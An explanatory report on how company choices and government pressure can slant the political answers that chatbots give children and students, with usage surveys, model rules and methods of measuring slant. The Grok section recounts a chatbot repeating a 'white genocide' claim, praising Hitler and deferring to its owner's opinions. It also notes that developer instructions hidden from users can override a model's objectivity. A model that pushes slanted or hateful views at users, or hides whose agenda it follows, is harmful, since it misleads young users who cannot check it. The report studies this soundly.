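# Company and government influence on the AI chatbots that children and students use

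## What is the worry, and how do young people meet commercial chatbots?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Private companies in the United States and China build ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which are among the best known. Children and students use chatbots for homework, advice, companionship and looking things up. They also ask about matters on which adults disagree, such as who was to blame for a war, whether a tax is fair or which phone is worth the money. The company that makes a chatbot has some influence over how it answers such questions, and the government of the country where the company operates may too.

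People come to this worry from quite different directions. American conservatives complain of left-leaning answers. Other critics point to Elon Musk's hold over Grok, to Chinese censorship in DeepSeek, or to advertising. The culprits differ, but the complaints have the same structure, which breaks down into four claims:

1. Companies and governments have aims of their own, such as political values, national interests or profit.
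2. Those aims tilt the answers that chatbots give.
3. Young users receive the tilted answers.
4. The answers change what young users learn or believe.

The feared harm requires all four conditions to be true, and each needs separate evidence. Laws, business models and owners' public statements can show that a company or a government has an aim. To show that answers tilt, someone has to ask the chatbot many questions and score its answers. Surveys and usage records show who asks chatbots questions and roughly what they ask about. The best evidence that answers change minds comes from experiments in which some people read tilted answers and comparable people do not.

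One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A chief executive may voice strong opinions that don't affect the company's chatbot. A chatbot may be biased on monetary policy, which few twelve-year-olds ask about. A student may copy a one-sided paragraph into an essay and forget it within days. People often overlook this in public debate, for example when someone posts a screenshot of one odd answer and concludes that a company is indoctrinating a generation.

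### What lies behind an answer, and what counts as slant

The model is the trained system that produces a chatbot's text. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. After this stage, it can continue almost any passage but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the company uses example answers, ratings of answers, and written rules to shape how the model answers. The company, or a customer that rents the model, can then add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. A maths tutor's system prompt might include instructions to be encouraging, keep to the syllabus and never give away the solution. Many products can use the same model, each with its own system prompt.

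Slant means a consistent tilt of answers towards one side of a contested question, whether or not anyone intended it. If a pupil asks about nuclear power and the chatbot dates the Chernobyl accident to 1996 instead of 1986, that is a factual error. If it always dwells on accidents and leaves out carbon emissions, or the reverse, that is slant, even if every sentence is true. Unfair treatment of groups, such as giving the same essay a lower mark when the name at the top sounds foreign, is a separate problem. So is unsafe content, such as sexual messages or encouragement to self-harm. These categories can overlap, since errors that always favour the same side amount to slant, but they need different tests and remedies.

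They also differ in how easily a child can notice them. In March 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children's safety online, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 17% recalled one producing something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and a third of that group had told a trusted adult. A survey like this counts only what children noticed, so it will tend to miss a one-sided account of a war, which does not look wrong to a child hearing of the war for the first time.

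### How much young people use chatbots, and for what

The same survey gives the most detailed breakdown by age. Every row covers everyone in the sample except the last, which covers only children who use AI.

| Children in the United States, March 2026 | Age 9–12 | Age 13–15 | Age 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have met AI summaries in search results | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
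| Have used an AI learning tool | 31% | 41% | 47% |
| Have used an AI writing assistant | 18% | 37% | 55% |
| Would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| Use AI for schoolwork every day | 12% | 24% | 30% |

Among the children who used AI, 89% had used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork. Fewer had asked it about their health or body (57%), decisions about their future (49%), or their feelings and personal problems (37%). When asked which AI they used most, 40% named OpenAI's ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's products, so the choices of these two companies reach most of these children.

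Other American surveys give different totals. Common Sense ran a second survey, of 1,211 young people, and published the results in October 2026. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), just under half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, including 36% of 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. That is lower than the 58% found in March, perhaps because the later survey was about free time. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot, as reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The surveys reached different children and asked different questions, so no single total should be relied on, but chatbot use is common even by the lowest.

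The widest view beyond the United States comes from an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, run by the polling company Gallup with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. (The title of Gallup's page on the study also names Pinterest, the social media company.) Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported for the news site 404 Media that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use was lowest in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, at about 20%, and almost 40% in Brazil. Most of the detailed surveys come from the United States, where young people are among the lighter users.

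A much larger survey covers schoolwork. It is part of PISA, the test that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives 15-year-olds every few years. The OECD says more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on average across OECD countries, 86% of students had used chatbots for at least one of the schoolwork purposes on the questionnaire. About one in five did so almost every day. Use varies greatly by country, and *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (The Star, 2026) puts the share who never or almost never use AI for schoolwork at almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam. Yet about 35% of the young Japanese in Gallup's survey used AI daily. Gallup's respondents were older on average and its question was broader, so the two findings can both be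 right, but the difference is a reason not to treat schoolwork use as a measure of all use.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and about one in five to get news. Heavy reliance for schoolwork was unusual. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a summary by California's association of school boards, quotes Pew's breakdown: 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, 23% a little, and 45% had never used one that way. The news figure is the most relevant to the worry about influence, because the schoolwork figures don't separate subjects such as history and chemistry, and a pupil who asks about photosynthesis is unlikely to encounter propaganda. Young people receive a very large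 number of answers from chatbots, but it is much less certain how many of those answers touch on contested questions.

### The routes by which chatbots reach young users

The simplest way for children to meet a commercial chatbot is to use a general one on their own phone or computer. Common Sense Media found that 78% of children who use AI do so on their own device. In this case, the company's standard settings apply, and no teacher or school has helped choose them.

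Young people also encounter AI through search engines, though less obviously. Three-quarters of American 9- to 17-year-olds have seen the AI-written summaries that now appear above search results, which is more than have used a chatbot. A child who types a question into Google can get a reply written by Google's own model without deciding to use AI.

Children also meet chatbots through school. About 44% of children who use AI do so on a school computer or tablet. A school may leave a public chatbot unblocked or give pupils accounts on a version with its own restrictions. El Salvador has chosen one company's chatbot for a national programme. Pupils may also use tutoring products, which often run on another company's model. Khanmigo, a tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, launched in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. In such products, the model developer's training and the tutoring provider's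 system prompt both shape what pupils read.

A chatbot could also influence pupils through feedback on their written work, even if they never ask for its views. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she runs her essays through Grammarly or ChatGPT to have them "graded, so to speak", and then edits accordingly. If the chatbot consistently rated one side's arguments as weaker, a student in her position would receive that slant as advice on how to write well.

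Teachers use chatbots too. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, reports that teachers are developing lesson plans with AI, that chatbots in some American districts give students feedback on their work, and that research on how any of this helps students is extremely limited. Surveys that ask children about their own use will not count a pupil who has never opened a chatbot but is given a worksheet made with one. The teacher has at least had the chance to read that worksheet first.

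Toys also bring chatbots to younger children. In 2025 the toy maker FoloToy was selling a talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of the surveys above covers children under nine, so they do not show how many young children talk to such toys.

On several of these routes, young users may not know whose model is answering. The tutor or the bear carries its own brand, and its maker can switch model suppliers without changing the name. This is a matter of candour, but it also limits how far test results apply. Results for ChatGPT carry over only partly to a tutor that uses the same model under different instructions, and not at all to one that has switched to another company's model. Pupils are also not well prepared to judge the answers for themselves. Only half of the children in Common Sense Media's survey had heard from a school or teacher how to tell whether information from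 AI is accurate. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA results, students from better-off families more often report learning to assess AI-generated information at school.

### Why a textbook is easier to inspect

Slanted teaching material is much older than chatbots, and school systems have ways of dealing with it, though they differ over who chooses the books. Japan's education ministry examines textbooks before schools may use them, the State Board of Education in Texas holds public hearings, and schools in England pick their own. None of these arrangements guarantees a fair book, and a ministry can approve or even require a slanted one. But the text is fixed, every pupil in the class has the same one, and anyone who gets a copy can check it. When the Japanese ministry approved a history textbook in 2001 that critics accused of playing down Japan's wartime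 conduct, South Korea's government could list the passages it wanted changed. Fixed texts have also helped economists measure how a new set of textbooks in China affected students' political views.

A chatbot writes a new answer for each pupil. The answer depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, any web pages the chatbot has looked up, and chance in how the model picks its words. Two pupils can therefore ask the same thing and get different answers, and usually nobody else sees either one. The company can also replace the model or rewrite the system prompt overnight, without the new edition that would alert parents to changes in a textbook.

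Anyone who wants to inspect a chatbot therefore has to work from samples. Asking 200 contested questions in five wordings, ten times each, produces 10,000 answers, which describe only one version of one product at one time. Software can ask the questions, though, so an outsider can question a public chatbot more thoroughly than any committee ever questioned a textbook author. Pupils can also ask a chatbot for the other side of an argument, which they can't get from a book if its author left it out. Products behind a school login are the hardest to check, because outsiders may have neither an account to test with nor a copy of the system prompt.

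## How do a company's values get into a chatbot's answers?

A company makes many decisions before a chatbot answers a question, from which text to train it on to how to filter its finished replies. Any of these decisions can bias the answer, and the people who make them may not notice. Some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
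| Pretraining text | The company's engineers | A general summary at most |
| Example answers and ratings | The company, which picks the raters and instructs them | Very little beyond the company's own description |
| Written rules | Company staff | The published version, if there is one |
| System prompt | The company, and any customer that builds a product on the model | Some companies' prompts, few customers' |
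| Web search | The company and its search supplier | The links, if the product shows them |
| Filters and refusals | The company, sometimes under legal orders | The refusals, but seldom the rules behind them |
| Settings for minors | The company, with some controls for parents and schools | Published principles, and the answers a test account gets |

An example shows how a tilt could arise at each stage. Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot, "Should 16-year-olds have the vote?" Austria and Brazil allow it, but most countries don't. Supporters point out that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax. Opponents doubt that they are mature enough, or note that the law treats them as children in most other ways. Everything below about this pupil is hypothetical and doesn't describe a test of any real chatbot.

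### Training text, examples and ratings

Engineers usually begin pretraining with a huge copy of the public web and add books, computer code and licensed material. They then run software that removes duplicates, spam and text it scores as low-quality or offensive.

People who want to change a law tend to write more about it than people who are content with it. Supporters of lowering the voting age to 16 publish campaign pages, youth council motions and student essays, while people satisfied with 18 have little reason to write anything. A model's training data would therefore contain more and better-developed arguments for the change, even if nobody at the company had a view. Filtering the data could add to the imbalance. Software that selects prose resembling newspapers and encyclopaedias will keep the opinions of the people who write for them, and software that removes abuse will remove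 more text from whichever side swears more. A company could also deliberately exclude outlets it disliked, and the result might look much the same from outside.

In post-training, staff or contractors write example answers, and people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. Suppose a pupil asks whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote. One answer sets out both sides, and another does the same but adds that young people deserve a say in their future. A rater looking for friendliness may well pick the second. If many raters do so, the model learns to combine warmth towards teenagers with sympathy for votes at 16, though no rater was thinking about electoral law. Using a model as the rater doesn't remove this problem, because that model was also shaped by training text and post-training.

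Companies can also use this stage to reduce slant. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an account of how it trains and tests for even-handedness, writing that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. According to Fortune (2025), the company trained Claude not to sway users on "high-stakes political questions" and not to imply that one ideology is superior. A more critical article on the technology site The Decoder, *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, points out that the answers Anthropic rewards can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and treats the training as an adjustment to current political demands in the United States. The two accounts are compatible, because someone has to decide what a neutral answer looks like before training can reward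 it, and that decision expresses the company's values even when its purpose is to remove a bias.

### The written rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The company rewrote it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the new version, the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

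Objectivity is a default that others can switch off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this takes an explicit instruction, so that a change of viewpoint stays visible. But the instruction may come from a developer, OpenAI's word for a customer that builds on its models. Developers' instructions outrank users', and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that users may not be aware of the developer's. Subject to OpenAI's usage policies, the maker of a homework app could therefore tell the model to argue for letting 16-year-olds vote, and a 14-year-old using the app would take the result for the model's ordinary answer.

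OpenAI makes a stronger promise for ChatGPT itself, where it has committed never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. This commitment is part of its "red-line principles", which it encourages developers to follow but does not require them to. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found those principles unchanged in October.

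Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes, legal and communications staff are among those who weigh in, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that it had also consulted about 1,000 people outside the company in pilot studies. One of the three stated goals in the 2025 text is to protect OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model, although they help settle how it should read an ambiguous rule.

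Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words. Its primary author is Amanda Askell, who leads the company's personality alignment team, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The constitution is addressed to Claude and puts more weight on character than the Model Spec, which is mainly for human readers and sets out rules and their order of priority. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz objects that the document does not name anyone who must approve changes.

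Anthropic has also given Claude more specific instructions on politics, and Fortune reports that in 2025 the company rewrote Claude's system prompt to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and to use neutral terms. Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that people who hold it would think the speaker held it too. If a pupil asks about the voting age, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules should lead to much the same first answer, with a fair case for each side and no verdict. If the pupil then asks, "But what do you think?", OpenAI's rules allow the model to take a side. Anthropic's instruction to avoid unsolicited opinions doesn't settle what Claude should do, because the pupil has asked for one.

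Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the code can't have shaped the answers its models gave in 2026. A separate document, Microsoft's *Safe Participation Framework* (2026), covers young people. In it, the company accepts responsibility both for protecting them from harm and for making sure they benefit from technology. The framework's first pillar is "safety by design".

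A written rule describes how a company wants its model to behave, but models do not always comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit this about their own models. OpenAI says this can happen because training lags behind a new rule, teaches the opposite by mistake, or fails to cover situations that come up in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then answer unfamiliar questions badly. For example, if a company's training examples of balanced answers were mostly about abortion and gun control, the model might handle both topics well but still favor one side when asked about the voting age.

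### Instructions, searches and filters

A system prompt can tilt an answer even if it never mentions politics. An instruction to encourage pupils and build on their ideas is sensible for algebra, but if a pupil writes that 16-year-olds obviously should have the vote, the model may praise the idea and add three more reasons for it. OpenAI does not publish its own system instructions, partly because of concerns about security and misuse, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. A researcher who finds a tilt in ChatGPT's answers will therefore have trouble telling whether it comes from the model or from the instructions.

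Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The company chooses the search engine and which sources to trust, but site owners compete for the top search results, and a campaign for votes at 16 may rank first because it has the best page. Pupils can follow the links to the pages a chatbot cites, which nobody can do with its training text.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check questions and answers and can block them. The model may also refuse to answer without a filter. A filter meant to prevent bullying by blocking demeaning remarks about groups might stop "Are teenagers too immature to vote?" but allow "Is it unfair to deny teenagers the vote?" The chatbot would then help pupils who argue for giving teenagers the vote but not those who argue against it. Governments can also order companies to block topics, as China's does.

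### What changes for users under 18

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025, after showing them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the subjects that call for extra care: self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexual role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, body image and eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Politics is not on the list. The rest of the Model Spec applies to teenagers as it does to adults, so the chatbot should by default be as objective with a 14-year-old as with a 40-year-old.

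There are reasons for leaving politics off. A chatbot that avoided it with teenagers would be little help with history or civics homework, and one of the principles is to treat teenagers "like teens", without talking down to them. But leaving it off also means that these protections don't specifically address slant, so a teenager who knows less about the subject than an adult gets no extra encouragement to look for the other side.

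OpenAI first applied the protections to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. In December 2025 it was starting to introduce software that estimates age. If the software is unsure, ChatGPT uses the under-18 settings and lets adults prove their age. Anthropic has required users of its own Claude app to be at least 18, so a school pupil is more likely to use Claude inside another company's product.

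### Grok in 2025

The best-documented case of a company changing its chatbot's political answers is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. The company changed Grok's system prompt several times within a few months, and outsiders could read many of the changes.

In February 2025, someone at xAI changed its chatbot's instructions in a way that shielded Musk from claims that he spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (The Decoder, 2025). He said the company's review had missed the change.

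In May an xAI employee acting alone added a passage to Grok's system prompt about "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that white farmers there face organised extermination. Grok then repeated the claim in public, including in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI soon removed the passage, called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

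The July changes to Grok came from Elon Musk, the head of xAI. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* traces them to June, when a user on X complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as more deadly than left-wing violence. Several studies support that description. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, Grok's instructions called for "politically incorrect" answers. xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon noticed a shift to the right. In one answer, Grok warned that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the federal government.

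Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, blamed a code update that was separate from the underlying model, and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On 11 July it gave Grok new instructions to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 8 July Grok had said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but after the new instructions it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

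Another change that summer shows the owner's influence most directly. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's next answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's long-standing concerns, as WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts.

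The same month, xAI's newly released model, Grok 4, leaned towards Musk's views, which xAI says it did not plan. Grok 4 shows users the steps it takes before answering, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that it often consulted Musk's positions, for instance when asked whether humans should colonise Mars. xAI's explanation, reported by The Decoder (2025), was that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to infer that it should agree with its maker, so it searched X for Musk's opinions. If that account is right, nobody had told Grok to follow its owner. To stop this, xAI added an explicit instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

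The New York Times measured the effect of the prompt changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and reporters submitted them through the connection that xAI offers to programmers. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

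Putting old prompts back is a good way to find a cause, because if the answers change, the prompt is the most likely reason. Forty-one questions are few, though, and a chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the overall direction is more reliable than the exact shares. The leftward shift on a third of the questions is evidence against the idea that an owner can simply set a chatbot's politics. Musk had complained for years that Grok was too "woke", and his company's fixes apparently made it more so on some of the subjects he cared about. The figures cover only a few weeks in 2025. Later adjustments brought Grok closer to neutral again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

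### How to tell an intended slant from an accident

Calling a slant intended requires showing that something the company did caused it and that the company wanted the result. Three kinds of evidence bear on these two points, but they don't support both equally well.

The most useful evidence is a dated change to a chatbot's instructions, provided that outsiders can ask the same questions with the old and new versions. Comparing the answers establishes the cause, and the wording of the instructions, together with what the owner said at the time, gives evidence of the aim. Both kinds of evidence exist for the July changes to Grok. The cause of the May incident is equally clear, and one employee evidently intended the change, but there is no good evidence that the company did. It is fair to blame xAI for letting one person rewrite a public chatbot's instructions, but that is a different charge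 from propaganda. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions had a cause inside the company but, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody intended them.

A published or leaked rule is good evidence of what a company wants from its chatbot, but poor evidence of how the chatbot actually answers. In January 2025 OpenAI removed a phrase about models being "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, a spokesperson said the edit was meant to "streamline" the text and that other documents still stressed objectivity. Whatever the reason for the edit, the paper was addressed to policymakers, and changing it did not retrain a model. A company can also publish a commitment to objectivity and still sell a chatbot that leans politically.

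Researchers can also compare a model before and after post-training. If the tilt appears only afterwards, the examples, ratings or rules probably caused it. If it was already there, the pretraining text is the more likely source. The comparison is difficult because a model fresh from pretraining is not yet an assistant, so researchers have to present each question as a text to complete. They also need both versions. Some developers of freely downloadable models release both, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not offer the public the early versions of their leading models. Even a clear result identifies only the stage, not the motive, so it can't distinguish the rater who preferred the friendlier answer about votes at 16 from an activist.

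Many people attribute left-leaning answers to a left lean in web text and among raters. This is plausible for the leading chatbots, but outsiders have not been able to test it properly. Grok provides some indirect support. xAI sold businesses a version without the editorial instructions, and its answers to the Times's questions were much more neutral than the public Grok's and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Musk had not been aiming for a chatbot that resembled his competitors', so the similarity is better explained by something the companies share. Similar training text and rating methods are obvious candidates. The similarity might also come from engineers who bring their habits with them when they change employers, or from models that learn from text other chatbots wrote.

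So Grok's owner probably did not intend whatever lean it had before the instructions. There is less reason to conclude the same about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leaders have not publicly objected to their own chatbots' answers in this way. Their stated policies of neutrality are only slight evidence against a deliberate tilt, because a company can easily publish such a policy without following it.

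An accidental slant can also become a choice once the company has measured it. The company can then retrain the model, add an instruction, tell users about the slant or do nothing. If it does nothing, it has accepted the slant, even if nobody there wanted it. Outsiders usually can't find out whether a company has ever measured its model's slant.

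## What would count as an even-handed answer, and how is slant measured?

Measuring slant requires first deciding what an unslanted answer would look like, and people use at least four standards. Some want the chatbot to give both sides equal space, while others want it to stay near the midpoint of public opinion, follow expert consensus, or refuse to take a side. These standards often lead to similar answers, so people can hold different ones for a long time without noticing that they disagree.

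Two questions a pupil might ask show where the standards conflict. One is whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming, which is a question of fact, and the other is whether 16-year-olds should have the vote, which depends mostly on values.

| Standard | Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Should 16-year-olds have the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half the answer goes to a view that very few climate scientists hold | A fair case for each side |
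| Midpoint of public opinion | "Probably", with more or less doubt depending on the country | An answer that changes with the country and the year |
| Expert consensus | Yes | Evidence on turnout and political knowledge, but no verdict |
| Refusal to take a side | No answer, although scientists have one | Both cases and no verdict |

On global warming, giving both sides equal space produces what journalists call false balance. In 2021, the UN's climate panel described human influence on warming as unequivocal. A pupil who reads three paragraphs for that view and three against it will be misinformed about the state of the evidence, even if each paragraph is accurate. Aiming for the midpoint of public opinion is little better, because public opinion doesn't measure the evidence. Surveys by Yale University have long found that roughly three in ten Americans think warming has mostly natural causes.

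Expert consensus is a poor standard for judging a chatbot's answer on whether 16-year-olds should vote. Political scientists can measure whether 16-year-old Austrians turn out to vote and how much they know about the parties. But they have no special authority on how much maturity a vote should require, and a chatbot that presented academics' own politics as expertise would be slanted. Many questions involve both evidence and value judgments. Whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, depends partly on what happens to jobs, which economists study, and partly on how to weigh some workers' gains against others' losses.

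Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California, proposes approval as a fifth standard in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their view, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. Stray argues that accuracy is not enough, because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. Stray also argues that a chatbot should not aim to have no effect on anyone's beliefs, since it would then have to lie to people whom the truth would persuade. Researchers could check the approval standard with a survey, which is an advantage. But if people who reject human-caused warming count as a side, an accurate answer may well fail to meet it, so someone still has to decide which topics count as controversial.

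### Which questions should schools treat as open?

Teachers had to decide which questions to present as open long before chatbots existed. The philosopher of education Michael Hand, building on work by Robert Dearden, proposed an influential criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Teaching a question as controversial means presenting several answers impartially and leaving the question unresolved. Hand argues that teachers should do this only when people can hold opposing views without going against reason, regardless of how many people disagree. He takes the purpose of education to be helping pupils think and act rationally, so he objects to presenting a question as open when evidence and arguments settle it, because this leaves pupils less rational than they could have been.

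Hand's line does not simply separate facts from values. No sensible teacher gives equal time to both answers on whether slavery was wrong, even though that is a question of value, and whether there is life elsewhere in the universe is an open question of fact.

The main objection is that people who disagree about an issue usually also disagree about which views on it are reasonable. Hand's own example is homosexuality. He holds that the arguments for its being morally wrong all fail, so schools should teach that it is not wrong. Many religious parents would reply that the arguments don't fail, and that Hand has built his own conclusion into the rule. In 2014, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith suggested a compromise called "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher argues for the better-supported answer but keeps the discussion open. The objection matters more for chatbots than for teachers,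 because one company's judgement of what is settled can reach millions of pupils. But if any disagreement made a question open, a determined group could reopen any settled question by disputing it persistently.

English law falls between the two. Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires state schools to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up at school or in school-organised activities. Academies, which are state-funded but independent of local councils, have similar duties under separate regulations.

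In 2007, a court considered what "balanced" means after a parent challenged the government's decision to send Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. The judge ruled that the word meant "fair and dispassionate" and did not require equal time for each side. He let schools show the film with guidance notes that pointed out where Gore had departed from mainstream science. Similarly, government guidance from 2022 says that schools need not present misinformation to balance the facts of climate change, but that how to respond to climate change may be a political issue.

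These duties bind schools, not chatbot companies. If a teacher tells a class to ask a chatbot about an election, the school's duty presumably covers what pupils read on the screen, but it does not cover a pupil who asks the same questions at home for fun.

The companies have had to make Hand's kind of judgement too. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist".

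### How researchers test for slant

The easiest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz. The Political Compass, a popular quiz, has 62 statements, each with four possible responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converts the responses into a position on a political map. Lott, who runs the website Tracking AI, quizzes chatbots every day and publishes their answers, which makes changes easy to spot. But the quiz has no "it depends" option, so a chatbot that would normally set out both sides has to pick one.

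The format of a quiz can change a model's answers. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models the same statements with and without an instruction to choose one of the options. The models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to choose, and different ones again when they could write freely. Rewording the question also changed answers. A quiz score is therefore weak evidence about what a pupil will read after asking for help with an essay.

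Open-ended writing tasks are closer to ordinary use. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models do 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports just over 148,000 texts in total, which is consistent with three for every combination of model, task and issue. The team classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions in the campaign.

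Comparing a model with political parties gives readers a familiar reference point, but it assumes that the midpoint between parties is the right standard. A model whose answers fall in the middle of Swedish politics would fall elsewhere in American politics. The middle isn't necessarily neutral either, since centrist parties also have policies and opponents. Sorting texts into three classes also discards much of what makes an essay one-sided, such as which facts it includes and whose arguments come last.

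Matched prompts test for slant without the need to find a political centre. The tester asks the chatbot for the same kind of help for two opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and one in favour of a Republican health policy, and compares the quality of the answers. This works well for detecting a chatbot that writes a fluent essay for one side and a grudging one for the other. It works less well where the evidence favours one side, because an honest chatbot should find more to say for that side. It can also miss latent bias, which is slant in answers to neutral questions, because the user indicates a side in every matched prompt.

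Researchers can also ask ordinary people to rate the answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean in models' answers on contentious topics. Such ratings measure perceived bias, which matters because people who think a source is biased may stop trusting it. They are a less reliable measure of slant in the text itself. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same television reports on the Beirut massacre to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, and each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. That effect can't easily explain Hall's result, since both parties saw the lean in the same direction. But raters also can't notice that an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, and this would be a bigger problem with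 12-year-old raters.

These methods usually rely on fresh accounts or on the programming interfaces that companies offer to developers, so they don't capture what a particular pupil sees. A single round of tests also goes out of date. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Engler and Metaxa (2026) argue that researchers should question chatbots daily or weekly and keep the answers, because nobody can go back and question last month's version.

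Tests inside real users' accounts would come closest to a pupil's experience. Volunteers could put set questions to their own chatbots or share past conversations, so the results would reflect their location, any settings for minors and the chatbot's memory of them. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their conversations can be very private. With children, researchers would also need parents' consent, and a child who knows that adults will read the conversation may ask different questions.

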